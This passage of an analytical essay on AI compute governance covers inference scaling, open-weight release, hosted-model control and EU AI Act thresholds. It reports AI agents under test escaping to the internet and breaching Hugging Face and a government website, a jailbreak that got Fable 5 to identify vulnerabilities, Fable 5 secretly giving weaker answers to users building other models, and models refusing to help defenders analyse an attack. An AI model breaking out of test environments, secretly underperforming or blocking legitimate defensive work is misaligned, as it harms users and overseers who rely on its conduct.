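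The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for regulating development. Rules on the sale of products would not have covered the unreleased model, because OpenAI was not selling it. Liability might still apply, but only if somebody discovers the harm and its cause. The Australian government did not detect the breach of its website, and learned of it from OpenAI almost twelve weeks later. OpenAI knew by late May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, that models under test had reached the open internet. A duty to report such events during testing could have given a regulator time to act.

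The incidents are weaker evidence that small, hidden deployments are the main danger. OpenAI is one of the best-known AI companies, and no regulator would have needed to measure its compute to find it. The incidents also don't show that a limit on training compute would have helped. OpenAI's remedies were tighter restrictions on network access, more isolated test environments, stronger access controls and better monitoring. A law to prevent similar breaches would have to govern how developers test and use their models internally. Regulators could use training compute to help decide which developers the law should cover, but not to determine whether those developers' tests were safe.

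## What happens to the link when a model can think longer at deployment?

The development argument links training compute to capability, and the deployment argument links deployment compute to reach. This division assumes that a model's capability stays fixed once training ends. Since OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, developers have also improved models' answers by using more compute on each task, which researchers call inference scaling.

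### Longer reasoning, more attempts and agents

The simplest way to use more compute at deployment is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each new token can build on the earlier ones. Writing 50,000 tokens takes a model at least a hundred times as many operations as writing 500.

Another way is to run many attempts and choose among them. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

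1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 87%. The system still has to identify a correct answer. Software can check a formal proof, but for an essay or a medical opinion the system has to ask a model to judge, and a poor judge wastes the extra attempts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of this process. It finds that extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but otherwise they may not be.

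Agents combine both methods over hours of work. An agent runs a command, reads the result, revises its plan and tries again, sometimes handing parts of the task to other copies of the model.

Extra compute at deployment was of little use with earlier models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains that these models wrote drafts too poor to make generating many of them worthwhile, and had trouble with long chains of reasoning. Many of the tasks people gave them were also about as hard to check as to do.

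Even with better models, the returns diminish, because each doubling of the compute per task tends to raise accuracy by a similar number of points. Blind repetition can produce much the same pattern, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out, so these steady gains don't prove that a model is reasoning well.

### The same chips, fewer users, better answers

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

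effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Increasing the inference compute on a task tenfold helps about as much as increasing the pre-training compute fivefold (10^0.7).

In the earlier example, 310,000 chips could serve a billion users with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. These chips process 10^13 tokens a day, which the company could divide in very different ways.

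| Tokens per user per day | Users served | Equivalent increase in pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 billion | None |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 5 times |
| 1 million | 10 million | 25 times |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 630 times |

The chips do the same total work in every row. An outsider who knew only that total could not tell whether a billion people were getting short answers or 100,000 people were getting very strong ones. The lower rows overstate what users would get, because long texts take more operations per token and most models stop improving well before they have used 10,000 times the compute.

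Inference scaling also reduces how widely a developer can deploy a new model on the day training ends. Ord notes that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the training cluster can handle only 1% as many tasks. In the example, the cluster would serve 470,000 users instead of 47 million.

Deployment compute could become a better guide to impact if people pay for long reasoning mainly when the answer matters, because tasks that take more compute would then tend to have larger effects. A developer can use 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematical problem as on a simple question. But the answer improves much less than compute increases, so a task's effect is unlikely to grow in proportion to the compute it uses.

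### How much training can inference replace?

The 0.7 in Ord's rule comes from research that predates reasoning models, including a 2021 study of board games and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. Ord summarises this research as showing that ten times the inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the top of that range, so doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Small differences in the rate matter a lot when inference increases by a large factor. Ten thousand times the inference would replace about 100 times the pre-training at the bottom of the range and 10,000 times at the top.

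Later work suggests that no single rate applies to every task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that a smaller model with well-allocated inference can beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems. It adds that the gain depends on the task and on how the system searches for answers and checks them.

Training also affects how much a model gains from extra inference. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), a theoretical study of a simple linear model, more training makes additional attempts at inference more productive. The best split of a compute budget therefore gives more to training than it would if the gains from training and inference were independent, until this effect levels off.

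Whether extra training or extra inference takes less compute depends on how much people use the model. Ord compares them by the total compute a model uses over its lifetime, in training and in answering questions. Ten times the pre-training compute usually means about three times the parameters, which triples the compute needed for every answer. For a model in heavy use, this roughly triples the lifetime total. Making every answer ten times as long raises the total almost tenfold and, by Ord's rule, helps less, so extra training is the better choice. For someone with only a few hard questions, extra inference takes far less compute.

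### What inference at deployment does to compute thresholds

That second case is a problem for rules based on training compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below governments' thresholds, might perform like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Someone with a single dangerous task could run that much inference. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, raising the inference for one task from 10,000 tokens to 100 million would take about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, again leaving out the extra compute needed for long texts. That is less than 1/400,000 of the model's training compute, and nobody monitoring a cloud company's total compute use would notice it.

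Ord's example assumes that the model can make good use of that much inference. With many techniques, results stop improving beyond a certain amount of compute, and Ord doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could use most of a 100,000-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes such a limit for GPT-5. The results of 32 runs on a set of hard mathematics problems ruled out that a hundred more runs would find many new solutions.

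However, the plateaus move as methods improve. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord first wrote that rapid inference scaling at deployment would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version published in October 2025, Ord wrote more cautiously that it would "potentially undermine" such measures.

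Including inference compute in the threshold would be difficult because the amount varies with each use. The same model could be above the threshold for one request and below it for the next. Ord also considers a lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning, but thinks it would make the rule more complicated and the boundary less clear.

### Inference as part of training

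Developers also run models during training to produce material that the same model or a new one can learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful reasoning more likely. Much of this work is inference, although it counts as training compute. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. A developer can also have a reasoning model write many proofs or programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and add them to the next model's training text.

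Repeating the process could in principle produce large gains. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind. It played against itself, searching through many possible continuations before each move. Its neural network then learned to predict the moves the search chose, and the next round of search started from the improved network. After 40 days of training, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. With search, it reached 5,185, while the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

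Inference during training can make a model better even when it answers immediately. It is unclear how far this would work for language models, because most uses of language, unlike a game of Go, have no definite winner. Ord warns that the gains might stop early or need ever larger models.

Inference during training poses less of a problem for thresholds than inference at deployment, if the rule counts post-training. The compute is then included in the training total, and the resulting capability is in the weights. The greater concern is that a company could secretly use a strong model to train a stronger one, and outsiders might not learn how capable its models had become until the next release.

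### Mathematics at $300 a problem

Tests with fixed budgets show what current models can do with extra inference. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsettled as of August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of inference and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check mathematical arguments. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

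In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five solutions. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test, so about ten times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. This is only a rough measure of the returns, because the later attempts used varying set-ups and some repeated conjectures the model had already settled. Four of the successful attempts cost more than $300, so the limit did exclude some solutions, but 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed.

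Extra inference also didn't make up for a weaker model. GPT-6 Astra settled one of the conjectures in all six of its attempts, once for $47, and succeeded in all four attempts at another. The other models failed at both with $300 each. They may have found useful arguments that they could not write in Lean, which can be a large task in itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise.

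Such results can look cheaper than they are when only the successes are announced. In the newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi calls the ten solutions a fantastic result for $2,000 of inference, but says the price should also include failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

The number of solved conjectures has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it does not separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a larger budget.

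### Cyberattacks with larger token budgets

In cybersecurity, a much smaller budget is enough to improve results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular let models work for much longer than evaluators usually allow. Raising AISI's limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt let models solve another 8% or so of its tasks. An attempt with the full 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

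AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. This 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding between 5 and 6 points.

Models released in November 2025 kept improving at token budgets where older models had levelled off, even though AISI gave both the same kind of supporting software. In later tests on simulated networks, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. The pattern may not extend to every field, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest it does not hold for all software engineering tasks.

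Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the figure is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at which the figure is lowest is a practical limit to inference scaling for that model and task.

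A model's measured capability therefore depends partly on how much inference compute the test allows. To keep models comparable over time, AISI calculates its trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved all six on every attempt. Studies that compare only training compute with test scores, as Mertens and colleagues did, can miss the effect of inference compute.

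### Does the cost last?

If strong answers stay expensive, inference scaling will limit them to a small number of users. Ord expects the cost to persist because he thinks reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to use longer reasoning. A company pays for that reasoning each time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, he reports that reinforcement learning raised the score on a set of hard mathematics problems by 6 percentage points when the length of reasoning was held fixed. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain.

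In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The estimate comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published for o1. On a mathematics exam, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore raised the score about half as much, so the same gain would take twice as many tenfold increases, four instead of two.

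Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning, but considers the figure of 10,000 uncertain. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. In a separate, much smaller-scale experiment, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of a given capability falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, which is equivalent to about five in a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that such trends may make small models look better than they are,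 because small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and that the decline could slow.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. It argues that part of the rise in compute per task comes from models now completing larger tasks. Writing a whole program takes more tokens than writing one function, however good the model is. The total cost can therefore rise even if each piece of work costs no more than before, and the useful comparison is with what a person would charge for the same task.

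Ord and Epoch AI are largely describing different things. Ord describes the cost of the best performance available at a given date, and Epoch AI describes how the cost of that performance changes afterwards. If a new capability at first needs 100 times the usual inference, the extra cost would disappear in two to three years at Epoch AI's rates. By then developers will probably be spending the savings on harder tasks, since Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Inference scaling therefore delays the wide use of each new capability without preventing it. The delay gives regulators some time, but a malicious user with one important task and enough money can use the capability as soon as it appears.

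### Does training compute still determine capability?

Ansari (2026) surveys the field in *Beyond Training* and concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Ansari gives three reasons: models can reason for longer, software around a model can turn it into a much more capable agent, and developers can compress capabilities into small models. In an example that is illustrative rather than measured, Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly may take only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. By Ord's rule, this hundredfold reduction in training compute would require about 700 times as much inference on each task.

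The claim that training compute determines capability was strictly false even before reasoning models, because models trained with equal compute already differed widely in capability. A weaker claim is that total compute still matters a great deal, but some of it has moved from training to use. On this view, training determines how much a model can do with a given amount of inference compute, and training and inference compute multiply each other's effects.

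The test results fit the weaker claim better. The models that did better with a small budget also gained more from a large one. If inference could simply replace training, older models would have caught up when AISI gave them more tokens, and the other four models would probably have settled the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled every time. What happens in training therefore still matters, but the results don't show how much of the difference is due to training compute, since the newer models also had better training methods and their developers haven't published FLOP figures.

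The weaker claim is less useful to a regulator, however, because capability depends on the compute used for a single task. The user or developer chooses that amount at the time, and a company's total deployment compute does not reveal it. Training compute is easier to measure, and Ansari would keep thresholds based on it as an initial filter, but the filter would need a wide margin. If models could make good use of up to 1,000 times the usual inference compute, Ord's rule implies that this would improve performance about as much as using 125 times the training compute. A threshold meant to catch every model that could perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP would then have to be slightly below 10^24, low enough to include DeepSeek-V3 and many weaker models.

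## What role is left for centrally owned compute once weights are public?

The deployment argument assumes that somebody can count the compute used to run a model. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this gets harder once a developer publishes the model's weights. Many people can then download the weights and run the model on their own chips. Wide use still takes a lot of compute in total, but not much of it has to be centrally owned, meaning owned by one developer or a few large cloud companies.

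Suppose a billion people use Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model card gives about 1 trillion total parameters and about 52 billion active per token, slightly more than the 49 billion in the earlier table. At 10,000 tokens a day per user and the chip speed assumed earlier, serving them takes about 40,000 chips. If Mistral owned all the chips, a regulator would have to look at only one company. But 2,900 organisations could do the same work with 14 chips each, roughly enough to hold one copy of the model, and none of them would stand out.

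In practice, the 2,900 organisations would need more chips than Mistral would, because their chips would often sit idle and serve fewer users at once. After the weights are published, total deployment compute is therefore harder to observe and a less accurate guide to how many people use the model.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A developer that hosts its own model handles every request, so it can count the tokens, refuse a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. In June 2026, the United States government used this control to take two models out of service.

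Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Requests to them were failing by 9:59 p.m., according to the newsletter article *Grounded*, which gets the weekdays wrong but agrees with Anthropic on the dates.

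Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. The government allowed some American organisations to use Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the repaired safeguard in place for all users, less than three weeks after Anthropic had withdrawn the model worldwide.

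In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland call the order the government's most significant intervention in an AI company's operations until then, and say it raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model at all. The order was also blunt, because Anthropic could switch the model off within hours but could not sort its users by nationality.

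Hosting also gives a developer power its customers may not want it to have. When Fable 5 detected that someone was using it to develop other language models, it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. *Grounded* recounts that developers found out within hours, and that Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make such restrictions visible.

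The withdrawal may also have removed less capability than the government hoped. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, the successor to the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it made the order look unnecessary. But if the result is correct, anyone with a copy of a suitable open-weight model had the same ability throughout the suspension.

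### What a developer gives up by publishing

Mistral had similar control over Large 4 for about three weeks. It offered a preview through its own service from 6 October 2026 and released the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral can still close its service and ask Hugging Face to delete the weights, but neither step affects the copies people have already downloaded.

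Sastry and colleagues relate this to what other researchers call the copy problem. States rely on contracts, copyright and criminal law to prevent unauthorised copying, but these work poorly across borders. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are different because only one user can use a chip's capacity at a time.

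Mistral keeps some legal control. Its licence lets people adapt the model and use it commercially, but according to news.at, a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer the model as a service to others. An established hosting company will probably comply, because Mistral can find it and sue it, but a criminal who runs the model privately has no reason to.

Some safeguards also remain only on the developer's own service. According to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral warns that the protections on its service do not carry over to copies hosted by others, who have to build their own. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests does carry over, because it is part of the weights. In Mistral's own tests, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests. But Mistral also adjusts its protections based on the live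 use it observes, which it cannot do for copies hosted elsewhere.

### Three ways to run an open-weight model

People can run a downloaded model on their own device or on a server they own or rent. They can also pay a hosting company by the token to run the model on its own chips. How much others can see of this use depends on which option the user chooses.

| Where the model runs | Who could see the use | Who could stop it |
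|---|---|---|
| Own laptop or desktop computer | Normally only the user | The user, or police who seize the computer |
| Own server | The organisation that owns it | The organisation, or a court or government that can compel it |
| Rented server | The cloud company sees the customer and the number of chips, but usually not the model or the requests | The cloud company, by ending the rental |
| Hosting company | The host can count tokens and could read requests | The host, or the cloud company whose chips it rents |

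A hosting company can do most of what the original developer could. It can refuse customers, install filters and stop offering the model. But several companies may host the same model, so none can withdraw it alone, and a customer they all refuse can still rent a server and run the model there.

Cloud companies are less able to know what a model is doing. Sastry and colleagues note that finding a data centre does not reveal which AI models it runs. The owners would have to monitor and report what their customers do, which raises privacy concerns, and distinguish AI work from everything else on the machines. A customer running a dangerous model on 14 rented chips may look much like one using the same number to analyse medical images.

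Private servers are even harder to find. Fourteen H100 chips draw about 18 kilowatts, roughly as much as fifteen American homes, based on the power figures that Sastry and colleagues give for H100 systems. The large clusters they describe as detectable draw over a thousand times as much.

Running a model locally is not a sign of bad intent. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, for which even a few tens of milliseconds is too long to wait for data to travel to a data centre and back. A local model also keeps working when the connection fails.

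### How much hardware one copy needs

Memory determines which of these options is open to a given user. The space that a model's weights take up is

gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters, even if it uses only a few of them for each token. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, saves memory but loses some precision.

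| Model | Memory at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | 80-gigabyte chips needed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| A model with 40 billion parameters | 80 GB | 40 GB | 20 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | 6 |
| Mistral Large 4 (1.05 trillion) | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | 14 |

The largest gaming cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits with 12 gigabytes left over for the conversation. Mistral Large 4 is far too big for such a card. The examples on its model card all use eight data-centre chips, according to news.at. To hold the model at 8 bits, each of the eight needs more than 131 gigabytes of memory, which newer data-centre chips have. Mistral also supplies a compressed version for Nvidia's latest chips. Most households could not afford such a server, but a university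 department or a medium-sized company could buy or rent one.

A machine that can hold a model may still be too slow for some uses. To write each token, a gaming card has to read all 20 gigabytes of the 40-billion-parameter model. A top card reads about 1.8 terabytes a second, so it can write at most 90 tokens a second in a single stream. In the cyber tests described earlier, a model was still improving at 100 million tokens, which would take the card about 13 days to write. Running several attempts at once would shorten this, but the rack of 72 chips in Epoch AI's calculation could produce 100 million tokens in about four minutes if the work divided into hundreds of parallel attempts.

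Inference scaling gives owners of large clusters an advantage that remains after the weights are published. With more chips, they can get better answers from the same model, or get them sooner. This matters most when time is short, because someone who can wait two weeks for a result may need only one chip.

### How soon open models catch up

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models only months behind the best closed models, which would give governments much less time to prepare for what a new model could do than a lag of several years would. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

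Models that fit on a gaming card take longer to match the frontier, but they trail it by a year or less on four measures: two sets of exam questions, an index that combines several tests, and a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking skill in January. By these estimates, only its developer and anyone who stole its weights could run a model with that skill until an open-weight model matched it, between May and August. Running the open-weight model would require a small server with about a dozen data-centre chips. By the following January, a gaming card could run an equally capable model, so almost anyone could use the skill.

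The later dates in this example are less certain than the earlier ones. Small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the lag in practical skill may be longer than a year. The estimate for gaming cards dates from 2025, and much frontier progress now comes with longer reasoning, which is slow on a single card.

Mistral's claims for Large 4 fit the shorter estimates. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 beat it in blind coding comparisons. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 about five weeks before Mistral published Large 4's weights. But second place does not show how large the gap was, and all of the test results come from Mistral. Chinese open-weight models are ahead of Large 4 on a broader index of capability.

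These estimates describe what developers have published so far. Training a model like Large 4 still takes a large cluster, and a company that can afford one may keep its next model closed. The lag would then grow even if the company's models kept improving. For open-weight models, centrally owned compute therefore matters most before release, when a government can still identify the developer and ask what it is training.

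### Who owns the chips

A few large technology companies probably own most of the world's AI chips. Many developers rent from them, so a model can depend on both its developer and the company that owns the chips. Anthropic, for example, had to restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. People who want to run an open-weight model usually rent too. Sastry and colleagues say that renting chips from a cloud company is more common than owning them. They cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide had more than 100 megawatts of power capacity in 2023.

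A government could therefore learn a lot about how large open-weight models are used from fairly few companies. Denying someone access to compute would be harder, because a customer refused by one cloud company can try another, and no single company dominates the rental market.

Nobody knows exactly how much open-weight use runs on large clouds, because use on private machines goes unreported. Download counts don't measure use, since one download may serve a million customers or none, and people can pass on copies without downloading the file again. Hosting companies can count the tokens they sell, but the total across all hosts would still leave out private use.

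Centrally owned compute keeps most of its role in mass use of the largest models. The 40,000 chips in the example are still needed, and running them in large data centres is much cheaper per user. Most customers also do not want to maintain a server. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that household amounts of consumer hardware could not run frontier models efficiently at large scale, and this is still true of models with a trillion parameters. Publishing the weights mainly changes whom a regulator has to ask about use, which may be dozens of hosts with partial records instead of one developer with a complete record.

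Small models can reach many people without any central compute. In the earlier calculation, serving Llama 3.1 8B to a billion users took about 6,200 data-centre chips. But the model takes up only 4 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per weight, so those people could instead run it on computers they already own. A regulator who looked only at data centres would then see no deployment.

The role of centrally owned compute shrinks most for small deployments of capable models, which can do serious harm with little compute. An organisation with one server can run Mistral Large 4 day and night without anyone's permission. Neither a count of the large companies' chips nor their customer records would reveal this, unless the organisation rented the server from one of them.

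### Modified and stolen copies

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them, usually with very little compute. For example, by the formula for training compute, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens of new examples takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^7, or about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. One chip at the speed assumed earlier could do that many operations in 23 hours, although it takes several chips to hold the model. The original training run used about 1.6 million times as much compute.

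A short round of training like this can make a model better at one task or less likely to refuse harmful requests. The 96.6% refusal rate therefore applies only to the version of Large 4 that Mistral published. More training can also make the model more capable. Mistral attributes Large 4's gains since the preview to three further weeks of reinforcement learning, and other organisations with enough chips could train it further.

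Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of publishing weights, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

A closed model's weights can also be stolen. At 8 bits per parameter, a file the size of Mistral Large 4's would take a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Sastry and colleagues point out that a company can expel intruders who are using its chips as soon as it detects them. Expelling them does not recover any weights they have already copied.

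Stealing a model's weights weakens central control less than publishing them does, at least at first. A thief who wants to keep the theft secret cannot easily ask a well-known company to host the model, so the first users will probably be few. A criminal group could run one or two copies on chips rented under a false name. A government with its own data centres could run many more, and another country's rules on compute would not apply to it. If the thief posts the weights online, the model becomes an open-weight model that its developer neither chose to release nor prepared for release.

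Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The letter defends distillation as widely used and says targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. A developer that hosts its model can search its records for large-scale copying and block the accounts responsible, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because the copying may happen on someone else's machine.

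### The dispute over open weights in 2026

More than 200 companies and organisations signed the letter, which appeared on 24 July 2026. They include Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter argues that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and spread the benefits of AI more widely. It asks governments to help researchers and new companies get compute, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

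Many of the signatories would gain from wider use of open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent them out. Thousands of organisations running their own models could need more chips than a few developers serving everybody, as in the example of Mistral Large 4. The number of signatories is therefore weaker evidence for their arguments, though these interests don't make the arguments wrong.

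The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports the letter's point about dependence. Customers worldwide lost a model in one evening on the orders of a government most of them had no say in. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* links the American restrictions of June 2026 to greater demand for European models that export controls cannot reach. A government that uses its control over hosted models may therefore push some users towards models it cannot control.

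On security, the letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Brookings supports this with the example of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the break-in with Claude Opus and Fable, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one. The company then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped it work out how the agents had got in.

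This is good evidence that strict safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence that weights have to be public, because a developer can instead give trusted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for access, and the developer decides who counts as trusted.

The letter also compares open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison works for flaws that users want to fix. If researchers find that a model writes insecure code, its developer can publish a better version, and most users will gladly switch. But the comparison fails when a model helps people do harm, because those who want that help will keep the old version, and there is no equivalent of the classifier that Anthropic applied to all of Fable 5's users at once.

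Much of the disagreement is about how much a particular release adds to what people can already do. Anthropic proposes a similar test for the severity of a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak scores low if existing tools, including weaker models, already give the same ability. By that standard, publishing a model that is no better than existing open-weight models adds little risk, while publishing one that is well ahead of them adds more until other open models catch up.

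The short lag therefore supports arguments both for and against restricting a release. If other developers will soon publish something equally capable, a ban on one company's release would gain only a few months. Brookings similarly argues against banning Chinese open-weight models in the United States, because people elsewhere would keep using them if they were the best available. On the other hand, a few months may be enough for defenders to find and repair the vulnerabilities that a new model can exploit, and an early release takes that time away.

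Testing a model before release does not require a ban, and it makes more difference for open weights than for hosted models. Anthropic has promised the American government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before a wide release. The developer of a hosted model can later correct a problem that officials miss, but officials have to find problems in an open-weight model before its weights are published. This is hard to reconcile with the preference expressed in the letter for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", because thousands of people may already have the weights by the time anyone has demonstrated a harm.

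## How do laws use compute as a sign of impact?

Testing a model thoroughly takes time and skilled staff, so laws have to specify which models need it. The European Union and three American states do this mainly by training compute. They also use criteria based on users or revenue, but none of them sets a threshold for deployment compute.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those.

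The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the compute threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below it.

A presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. When it does, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. This argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so arguing that few people use the model would probably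 fail. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for the Commission's own decisions, including the number of parameters, the training data, training compute, tested capabilities, and the numbers of business users and registered end users. The Act has one numerical test of reach, quoted in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It gives no number for end users.

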